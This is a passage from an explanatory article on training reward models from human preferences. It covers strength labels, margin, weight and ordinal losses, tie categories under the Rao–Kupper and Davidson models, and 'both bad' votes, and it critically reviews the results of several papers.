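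The researchers also adapted all three losses for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The resulting chat models scored almost the same. On the chat benchmark Arena Hard, they scored 52.8 with the standard loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the weight, with 95% intervals of nearly three points either way. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 in the same order, with standard errors of about 1.7. Switching from DPO to reinforcement learning with the best reward model raised the Arena Hard score to 85.0, so the training method affected the results far more than how the loss used preference strength.

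### Learning the cut-offs

With margins, weights and soft labels, a developer has to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes ordinal regression as a way to learn this from the labels. It compares the three older methods with three ordinal losses: one with mirrored cut-offs for the two responses, one with separate cut-offs, and an "all-threshold" loss. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for each cut-off, which is larger the further the reward difference lies on the wrong side, rather than calculating the probability of a label.

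When the cut-offs are learned, the model can keep lowering its loss by making the numbers bigger, without learning anything new. Suppose the reward differences for all the training pairs already fall between the right cut-offs. Doubling every score and every cut-off keeps them there but makes the noise smaller by comparison, so the loss falls. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty on large cut-offs. Developers no longer have to choose margins by hand, but they have to choose the strength of this penalty, and the best value varied with the model and the dataset.

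The researchers trained Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which checks whether reward models can detect subtle differences without being influenced by style. Three models, two datasets and two benchmarks give twelve settings. The averages in the table are calculated from the scores reported for each setting.

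| Loss | Average on RM-Bench | Average on RewardBench | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Weight | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |
| Ordinal, mirrored cut-offs | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Ordinal, separate cut-offs | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |

The results only partly support the paper's claim that its ordinal methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines". The version with mirrored cut-offs did best overall, but at least one older method beat it in five of the twelve settings. For example, the Zephyr model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 76.8 on RewardBench with mirrored cut-offs, the same as with the margin and lower than with the other four losses. The other two ordinal losses did slightly worse on average than the margin or the weight.

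The versions with mirrored and separate cut-offs differ by only three adjustable numbers in a model with billions, yet their scores differ by up to 7.9 points. Unstable training seems a likelier explanation for this gap than the researchers' own, which is that people's preferences are symmetrical. If preferences are symmetrical, a model with separate cut-offs should learn nearly symmetrical ones from thousands of pairs and score about the same. The researchers used a single random seed, so nobody can tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

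An experiment in the same paper with deliberately wrong labels suggests that the variation is large. The researchers moved a share of the strength labels one level up or down at random, so that "better" became either "slightly better" or "much better". The RewardBench average was 84.3 with the original labels, 80.8 with 75% of them moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. The reasoning score fell from 80.4 to 72.6 and then rose to 88.1. Moving more labels can't plausibly have improved the reasoning score by 15 points, so much of this change must be chance. Most of the differences between losses in the main comparison are smaller.

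The researchers conclude that learned cut-offs make the model robust to miscalibrated labels. Alternatively, the exact strength may contribute little to accuracy on these benchmarks, which test only whether the better response gets the higher score. Moving a label by one level never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. When the researchers instead replaced half of the labels with random ones, which often reversed the preference, the average fell to 75.7.

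#### Predicting the strength itself

Ordinal models can also predict the rating an annotator chose. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model with mirrored cut-offs predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. It predicted 60.2% of its training pairs exactly, so it had partly memorised them. The paper gives more prominence to results from HelpSteer3 validation data, which were about 55% exact and 85% within one level.

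For comparison, a model that always answers zero, the middle of the seven labels, would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time if the test pairs have about the same mix of labels as the whole of HelpSteer2. The ordinal model clearly learned something about strength, but less than a reader might infer from the 72.5% figure alone.

The researchers also fitted cut-offs to reward models already trained with a margin, a weight or soft labels. These models predicted 11% to 16% of labels exactly and 37% to 49% within one level, which is worse than always answering zero. The researchers conclude that a model must learn its cut-offs and scores together. But they fitted the cut-offs on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where memorisation can exaggerate the reward differences. Fitting them on fresh pairs would be a fairer test and would need little data,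 since there are only six cut-offs.

#### The 87% fall in the size of errors

The researchers measured the gap between the two scores when a reward model scored the wrong response on RewardBench above the right one. The gap averaged 3.827 for a model trained with the standard loss and 0.501, or 87% less, for an ordinal model trained with mirrored cut-offs. They conclude that the ordinal model's mistakes are confined to doubtful cases.

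These figures are in raw reward units, which the two losses define differently. The penalty on large cut-offs also keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, as the researchers show. The standard loss has no cut-offs to penalise, and it keeps falling as the scores of correctly ordered training pairs move apart, so rewards can become very large. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

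A difference in scale could account for nearly all of the 87% fall in average error. Dividing every score in the standard model by 7.6 would produce the same fall without changing a single decision. The largest errors fit this explanation, since they were about 20 for the standard model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, a ratio of 8, which is close to the ratio between the averages. Dividing each model's errors by the typical size of its reward differences would test this, as would converting the differences to probabilities after calibrating both models on the same held-out pairs.

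The number of errors fell from 433 to 282, which a change of scale can't explain. This is the only direct comparison with the standard loss, since the main results include only methods that use strength. It comes from the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, where the ordinal loss had its largest lead over the older methods on RewardBench. Some of the improvement may also come from extra data rather than from the strength of clear preferences, because the ordinal loss can learn from the 22% of pairs with a final label of zero and the standard loss can't.

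### Asking which preference is stronger

Learned cut-offs still assume that all annotators share them. That assumption can fail, as with Ana and Ben, who feel the same differences but describe them in different words. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by not asking people for strength. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, which saves the expense of human ratings. A confident mistake by the model could therefore produce a misleading margin.

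*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead showing the annotator two comparisons, each with a winner, and asking which winner is further ahead. Ana and Ben would give the same answer if they felt the same differences, because neither has to decide what "much better" means.

The method then uses the reward difference of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

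$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(d_{\text{strong}} - d_{\text{weak}}\right)$$

Suppose the kettle pair has a reward difference of 1 and a pair of answers about pruning roses has a difference of 1.6, but the annotator says the kettle preference is stronger. The loss is −log σ(−0.6), or 1.04, and training pushes the kettle scores further apart while holding the 1.6 fixed. Otherwise, the model could also reduce the loss by shrinking the difference between the rose answers or even reversing their order.

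Chittepu and colleagues tested the method with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. In DPO, a response's reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. They used the scores to determine which preferences were stronger, then paired the preferences in two ways. "Random" sampling pairs them at random, so strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two. "Iterative" sampling pairs every preference with the same number of weaker ones.

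| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight from scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

These figures are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, averaged over six training runs. Iterative sampling was much better at predicting which response had the higher score, but random sampling produced the better chat model. Chittepu and colleagues explain that iterative sampling gets more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones, which seem to matter more when the model writes its own responses. A reward model's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful it will be in training.

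In this experiment, the weighted loss also did worse than the margin loss in both tests of the chat models, although it had done better in Nvidia's reward models. The two experiments used different data, model sizes and training methods, so neither loss is clearly better.

In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly, using a sample of 5,000. Random sampling beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, and a margin taken from the scores beat it 56.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval, random sampling scored 11.1% and the score-based margin scored 10.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

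No people took part in either experiment. The reward model that judged the win rates was trained on UltraFeedback, so it may have favoured models that reproduced the patterns in that dataset. It is also unknown how much effort the method would require from human annotators. To compare two preferences, an annotator may have to read four responses to two different prompts, and it could be hard to decide whether a kettle explanation beats its rival by more than a rose-pruning answer beats another. If people found this as difficult as choosing between "better" and "much better", the method would lose much of its appeal.

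### Whether collecting strength has paid off

So far, strength labels from people have produced small gains in reward models. The margin added about half a point for Llama 2. On Nvidia's data, the margin added between 0 and 0.3 points, and the weight added about one point. Learned cut-offs reduced errors by 35%, a much larger gain, but that result comes from one training run of each kind.

Small gains are roughly what statistical theory predicts. For two closely matched responses, an answer on a five-point scale gives about as much information as 1.3 answers on a two-button form. A company that already has a million comparisons would gain little from 30% more, which fits Meta's experience that the margin mattered less as its data grew. The theory predicts a bigger benefit for clearly unequal pairs, but mostly in estimating the size of the difference, which accuracy benchmarks don't measure.

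The benefit of estimating preference strength more accurately depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Picking the best of several responses requires only their order. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between their scores, so more accurate estimates of strength could improve the final chat model even if the reward model's accuracy barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues' results with a margin suggest this, but their preference strengths came from AI scores. The closest test with strengths rated by humans, Nvidia's comparison of DPO losses, found no detectable difference.

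A graded scale still adds little work when annotators have already read both responses, and the strength labels have uses beyond the loss. Developers can use them to remove the weakest preferences, as Anthropic did, or put them back later. The labels also make test results easier to interpret. The Llama 2 helpfulness model was 63.2% accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from 80.7% on the clearest pairs to 54.7% on the closest. As chat models improve and more pairs become close, overall accuracy would fall even if the reward model judged each kind of pair as well as before. A developer with only binary labels could wrongly conclude that the reward model had become worse.

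## Reward models trained with and without ties

Unlike the standard loss, the ordinal loss could learn from pairs with a final label of zero. A developer who has such pairs, or ties that annotators chose themselves, can drop them, give each a soft label of 0.5, or train with a formula that includes a tie category, such as Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's.

Dropping ties and giving them soft labels are older practices than treating them as a separate category. Anthropic discarded its weakest comparisons, including ties, and Meta discarded pairs of similar responses for Llama 3. In robot learning, Cao and colleagues built on a method that stored "equal" as 0.5. Tie categories were introduced to language model training in the autumn of 2024, when two groups published versions within weeks of each other.

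### What each treatment does to a tied pair

Suppose the two kettle explanations have scores of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and the annotator marks a tie. If the developer drops the pair, the scores don't change. With a soft label of 0.5, the loss for a reward difference *d* and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d} = \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

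At *d* = 1, the slope is 0.73 − 0.5, or 0.23. Training moves against the slope, so it lowers A's score and raises B's until the two are equal.

If annotators had to choose and picked at random, the effect would be the same on average as with the soft label, but with added noise. The standard loss would push the scores apart by 0.27 half the time and together by 0.73 the other half, which averages to the same 0.23 push together.

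Under the Rao–Kupper model with cut-offs at ±*c*, the loss for a tied pair is the negative log of the probability of a tie, and the push on the scores is σ(*c* − *d*) − σ(*c* + *d*). The table compares the treatments. Negative numbers mean that training pulls the scores together. The last two rows assume that annotators call 24.5% of equally good pairs ties.

| Treatment | Tie, *d* = 1 | Tie, *d* = 3 | A wins, *d* = 1 |
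|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.45 | 0.27 |
| Rao–Kupper | −0.44 | −0.89 | 0.38 |
| Davidson | −0.18 | −0.40 | 0.32 |

When two responses are tied, the Rao–Kupper model pulls their rewards together most strongly because it treats the tie as evidence that the annotator felt almost no difference. That is more informative than the soft label, which treats a tie as an even chance of preferring either response. Davidson's model pulls the rewards together less strongly than the soft label does, but the difference shrinks as ties become rare.

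A tie category also changes how the model learns from wins. Under Rao–Kupper, the loss for a win is −log σ(*d* − *c*), which is the margin loss with a margin of *c*. If the data contained no ties, using this formula would just mean training with a fixed margin. Ties counteract the margin by keeping the scores of similar responses close.

### Labels that are right on average

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a general argument for soft labels. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1. On a three-point form, a preference for B is 0, a tie is 0.5 and a preference for A is 1. A five-point form adds 0.25 for a slight preference for B and 0.75 for a slight preference for A. The reward model trains on these numbers with the soft-label loss.

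Their only assumption about the annotators is that the numbers given for any pair average to the share of the population that prefers A, whichever scale the form uses. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first kettle explanation, A. On a two-button form, the assumption holds if 80% of annotators choose A. On a three-point form, it holds if 60% choose A and 40% choose a tie, or if 70% choose A, 20% choose a tie and 10% choose B, since both average 0.8 when A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and B as 0.

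If the assumption holds, every scale leads to the same reward model given enough data, because the soft-label loss is linear in the label and so depends only on the average label for each pair. Finer labels help when data are limited because they contain less noise. Choosing A with probability 0.8 turns a label of 0.8 into a binary label, so a binary label is a finer label with added randomness.

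The researchers express this gain in terms of Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that a model's performance on training data will carry over to new data. They prove that the complexity with any graded scale is no higher than with binary labels and no lower than with the true population shares. The theorem does not quantify the gain, and it ranks two graded scales only if adding noise to one could produce the other.

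#### When the average is wrong

People could easily violate the assumption. When one response is the other with a typo added, the share of people who prefer the clean copy is close to 1, but the average label may be only 0.75.

To deal with this, Liu, Pan and colleagues propose instructions telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Annotators would then be estimating other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. This would fix the typing-error case, but they don't test whether people can estimate such percentages, and someone with unusual tastes might do it badly.

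Ties can also make the average label differ slightly from the share of people who would choose A on a form without ties. Assume that this share is 80% and that the Rao–Kupper model is right, with cut-offs at ±0.5 in log-odds. On the three-point form, 71% then choose A, 16% choose a tie and 13% choose B. If A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and B as 0, the average is 0.79 instead of 0.80.

Careless answers shrink the reward differences that a model learns. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who sometimes judges a pair properly and sometimes answers at random to save effort. If a fifth of the answers are random, a true 80% preference for one response appears as 74%, and the estimated reward difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Their model covers only binary labels, but pressing "tie" on the same fifth of pairs would lower the average by the same amount if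 a tie counts as half a preference. A tie button would make the labels less noisy but wouldn't remove the bias.

### What finer labels are worth in simulation

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* used simulated labels in its experiments instead of collecting new ones from people. The researchers started from a public dataset of 77,016 pairs with binary labels and used an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model as an oracle. They divided its reward differences by 6.67 and converted them into probabilities, which stood in for the share of people who prefer each response. Then they sampled labels from these probabilities in a way that satisfies their assumption.

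They trained two models, a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, five times on each kind of label. The five levels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
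| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On held-out pairs, the differences between scales are about the same size as the variation between training runs. On RewardBench, most of the improvement came from adding a tie. Going from binary labels to three levels added about 3.5 points for both models, while going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma.

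The size of that benefit depends on how the simulated annotators behave. When the oracle gives a response a 65% chance of being preferred, the binary label is a win for the other response 35% of the time. The three-level label is a tie 70% of the time and a win for the favoured response 30% of the time. It is never a win for the other response, because the researchers sampled only from the two levels on either side of the oracle's probability.

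Real annotators sometimes prefer the less popular response even when they can choose a tie. For the pair with an 80% share, the simulated three-level labels have 63% less variance than binary labels, but the answers that the Rao–Kupper model predicts with cut-offs at ±0.5 have only 21% less. The gain from giving people a tie option would therefore probably be much smaller than 3.5 points.

The oracle is another reason for caution. It ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels pass on more of what it had learned, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from copying a much stronger model. The researchers connect their theory to this technique, known as knowledge distillation. The experiment shows how much finer labels can help if they are right on average, but it provides no evidence that people's labels are.

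#### Changing the share of ties

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied how many were ties. The loss in the table measures how far the reward model's probabilities are from the oracle's, so lower is better.

| Share of ties | Llama, loss | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, loss | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
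| 0% | 1.04 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 6.48 | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 93.4% | 76.7% | 0.60 | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 93.4% | 75.5% | 0.58 | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 92.7% | 77.5% | 0.61 | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 34.3% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% |

The researchers conclude that a certain proportion of ties improves reward models. The accuracy results give this modest support. Ties raised held-out accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points, but RewardBench accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, mostly by no more than the variation between runs.

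The effect on the loss is much larger. A model that scores the two responses in every pair equally has a loss of 0.69, and both models reached this loss when trained only on ties. When trained without ties, both had a higher loss because they were far too confident, even though they ordered more than nine in ten held-out pairs correctly. Every training pair had a definite winner, and the standard loss keeps pushing the two scores in such a pair further apart. Making ties a quarter of the training data was enough to stop this.

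These results favour ties more than the accuracy figures alone suggest, because the training set had a fixed size. Each tie replaced a pair with a winner, yet accuracy didn't fall until every pair was a tie. A developer who drops ties has no other pairs to replace them, so the training set shrinks. If a quarter of 32,768 comparisons were ties, dropping them would leave 24,576.

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that soft labels are better than the Rao–Kupper model because they need no tie parameter, extend easily to five levels, and avoid training the reward model to predict ties, since reinforcement learning never uses those predictions. The first point is stronger than it looks, because a single tie parameter may not be enough. Ameli and colleagues found that one parameter couldn't fit the ties between all pairs of chatbots, and a reward model must handle an even greater variety of prompts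 and responses. However, if the Rao–Kupper model holds, soft labels shrink the reward differences slightly, just as counting ties as half-wins does.

### Rao–Kupper in reward learning

That shrinkage is the main subject of Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They consider annotators who would like to call a tie but have to pick a winner, and who then pick at random. Each response receives half of the hidden ties, so a reward model trained with the standard loss learns a difference that is too small. If the true difference is *d*, the learned one is

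$$\hat{d} = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta\, e^{-d}}$$

where θ is the Rao–Kupper tie parameter. The error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), but the researchers argue that it can still be large. That depends on θ:

| θ | Ties on equally good pairs | Learned difference when the true one is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 24.5% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 |
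| 10 | 82% | 0.36 |

The paper's experiments use θ values of 2, 5 and 10, most often 5. Voters on public arenas declare ties much less often than a θ of 5 implies. At a more typical tie rate, the error is about 6%.

If annotators who had to choose followed their faint leanings, the standard loss would be exactly right. A study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues suggests that people do follow them, at least partly. Under forced choice, the radiologists picked the better image 66.8% of the time. They could have reached at most 56% if they had chosen at random between the images they called "comparable".

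Liu, Ge and Zhu first checked the theory on synthetic data with a known reward function. The model trained with ties came closer to the true reward differences than the model trained on random winners, by 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. These gains are small but grow with the tie rate, as predicted.

The researchers then tried to correct the error in data without ties by adding a correction to DPO and training a very small language model on Anthropic's public data. Accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% without the correction to 55.8% at θ = 2, 60.4% at θ = 5 and 59.6% at θ = 10. These percentages match 128, 134, 145 and 143 correct out of 240 test pairs. If the test was that small, each figure has a standard error of about three points. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another.

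These gains are hard to attribute to the theory. Anthropic had already removed the weakest preferences from the data, so few hidden ties should have been left to correct. The correction also seems to work in the wrong direction. As described, the algorithm converts the model's current difference into the larger "true" one and puts that into the standard loss. Training would then settle when the converted difference matches the data. With θ = 5 and a true difference of 1, the model's own difference would end up at 0.33, further from the true value than the uncorrected 0.58.

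In their last experiment, the researchers used two AI models to find ties in the same data. One model rated 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as equally good, and the other rated 3,553 that way. The researchers then mixed these ties with other pairs in various proportions and compared DPO with a Rao–Kupper version. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties increased, and it did best when every training pair was a tie.

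This result is weaker evidence for training on ties than it seems. DPO measures rewards by how far a model has moved from its starting point, so every reward difference is zero at the start. Training on a tie doesn't change the model when the difference is zero, so a model trained only on ties should stay where it began. That model beat one trained to prefer one response in each of the same pairs, so training on nearly arbitrary winners was worse than not training at all. This is a good reason to keep such winners out of the data, but it supports dropping the ties just as well as training on them.

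### Ties in direct preference optimisation

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared dropping ties with modelling them. Most of the experiments were on translation. A language model wrote 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a human translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and a French–English test used about 800 of each.

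For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers first trained a model on all the pairs in an existing dataset. For each post, they then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

One study trained ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone, and again with the tied pairs added. Ordinary DPO needs a winner, so the study labeled the slightly better translation in each tied pair as the winner. Adding the tied pairs lowered performance in all three tasks. When DPO was given a Rao–Kupper or Davidson tie category, models trained with the same tied pairs added performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone.

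Keeping the ties therefore did not improve peak performance, but the models stayed closer to the original language model at the same level of performance. Developers usually want this, because a model that drifts far from its starting point can lose other abilities. Training on a tie works against any change that would favour one of its two responses. This left the all-ties model unchanged, and it probably also kept these models closer to the original.

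The differences are clearer in the rewards. The next table shows results for translations not used in training, at the setting that allowed the model to move furthest from the original. The third column is the standard deviation of the reward differences on tied pairs, which would ideally be near zero.

| Training | Average difference, clear pairs | Spread, tied pairs | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
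|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

The last two columns use the Rao–Kupper formula to classify pairs in the first three rows and Davidson's in the fourth.

The model trained only on clear pairs gave translations of almost equal quality very different rewards, and which one scored higher was arbitrary. Its reward differences were larger in general, but that doesn't explain the result, because the spread on tied pairs was 1.6 times the average difference on clear pairs, compared with about 0.4 times for the models with a tie category. Together with the very high losses that Liu, Pan and colleagues found without ties, this suggests that a reward model trained on data like Anthropic's, without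 its closest pairs, may be badly overconfident about close pairs it scores later.

The tied pairs came from an automatic measure or from a model's own rewards, so they are cleaner than ties from people, with no lazy answers and no pairs that some annotators would have found easy to decide. The researchers assumed in both formulas that equally good responses tie half the time, and did not tune this figure.

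The study doesn't include the easiest alternative, a soft label of 0.5. At these settings and a reward difference of 1, the soft label's pull is 0.23, between Davidson's 0.12 and Rao–Kupper's 0.37, so it might well have performed similarly to both.

*TODO* (2024) also adds a tie category to DPO by extending the Bradley–Terry model. It reports consistently better results than ordinary DPO and leaves reward model training for later work.

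### Both-bad votes are not ties

A developer who trains on arena votes also has to decide how to treat "both are bad" votes. Early ranking code counted them as ties, which did limited harm when each chatbot had thousands of other votes, but in a reward model the same error affects the scores of individual responses.

Suppose two explanations of how to descale a kettle both recommend bleach, and the second also says to add vinegar, which makes bleach release chlorine gas. A voter sensibly presses "both bad". If the reward model already scores the first response 3 points above the second and the developer records a tie, the soft label pulls the scores together with a gradient of 0.45. Training therefore raises the score of the more dangerous answer, although the voter only said that neither was acceptable and gave no opinion on whether one was worse.

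The tie label also loses the information that the voter did give, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

When a reward model is trained with a tie category, counting both-bad votes as ties also distorts what it learns from the other votes. In the 2023 Arena sample, counting them this way raises the tie rate from 22.6% to 36%. If the responses were evenly matched, this would raise the Rao–Kupper cut-off from 0.46 to 0.75. The cut-off acts as a margin on every win, so the reward model would push the scores of winners and losers further apart in ordinary votes.

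Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, give "both bad" a probability of its own. They imagine a third competitor, a "bad" model whose score is always zero. If chatbots A and B have scores *s_A* and *s_B*, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}, \qquad P(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + \lambda e^{s_B} + 1}$$

with a matching formula for B, and a tie takes whatever probability is left. The parameter λ is at least 1 and plays the part of θ. If both scores are 2, the probability of "both bad" is 6%, and if both are −1, it is 58%. Adding a constant to every score now changes the predictions, so the scores measure absolute quality as well as the difference between chatbots.

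If a reward model used this formula for its responses, a both-bad vote would lower both scores. If the two bleach recipes scored −1 and −4, training would lower the first score by 0.27 and the second by 0.01. The gap would still narrow a little, but the vote would no longer raise the more dangerous recipe's score.

Frick and colleagues' system reads only the prompt and predicts how each of 130 chatbots would do on it, so it isn't a reward model. It also lets λ vary with the prompt, so it can learn that some questions produce more ties than others. The researchers trained it on up to 1.5 million votes and used it to send each question on Chatbot Arena to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. The best version scored 1389, 25 points above the best single chatbot available to it. All four versions in that test used the both-bad formula, so the result doesn't show how much the both-bad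 votes contributed.
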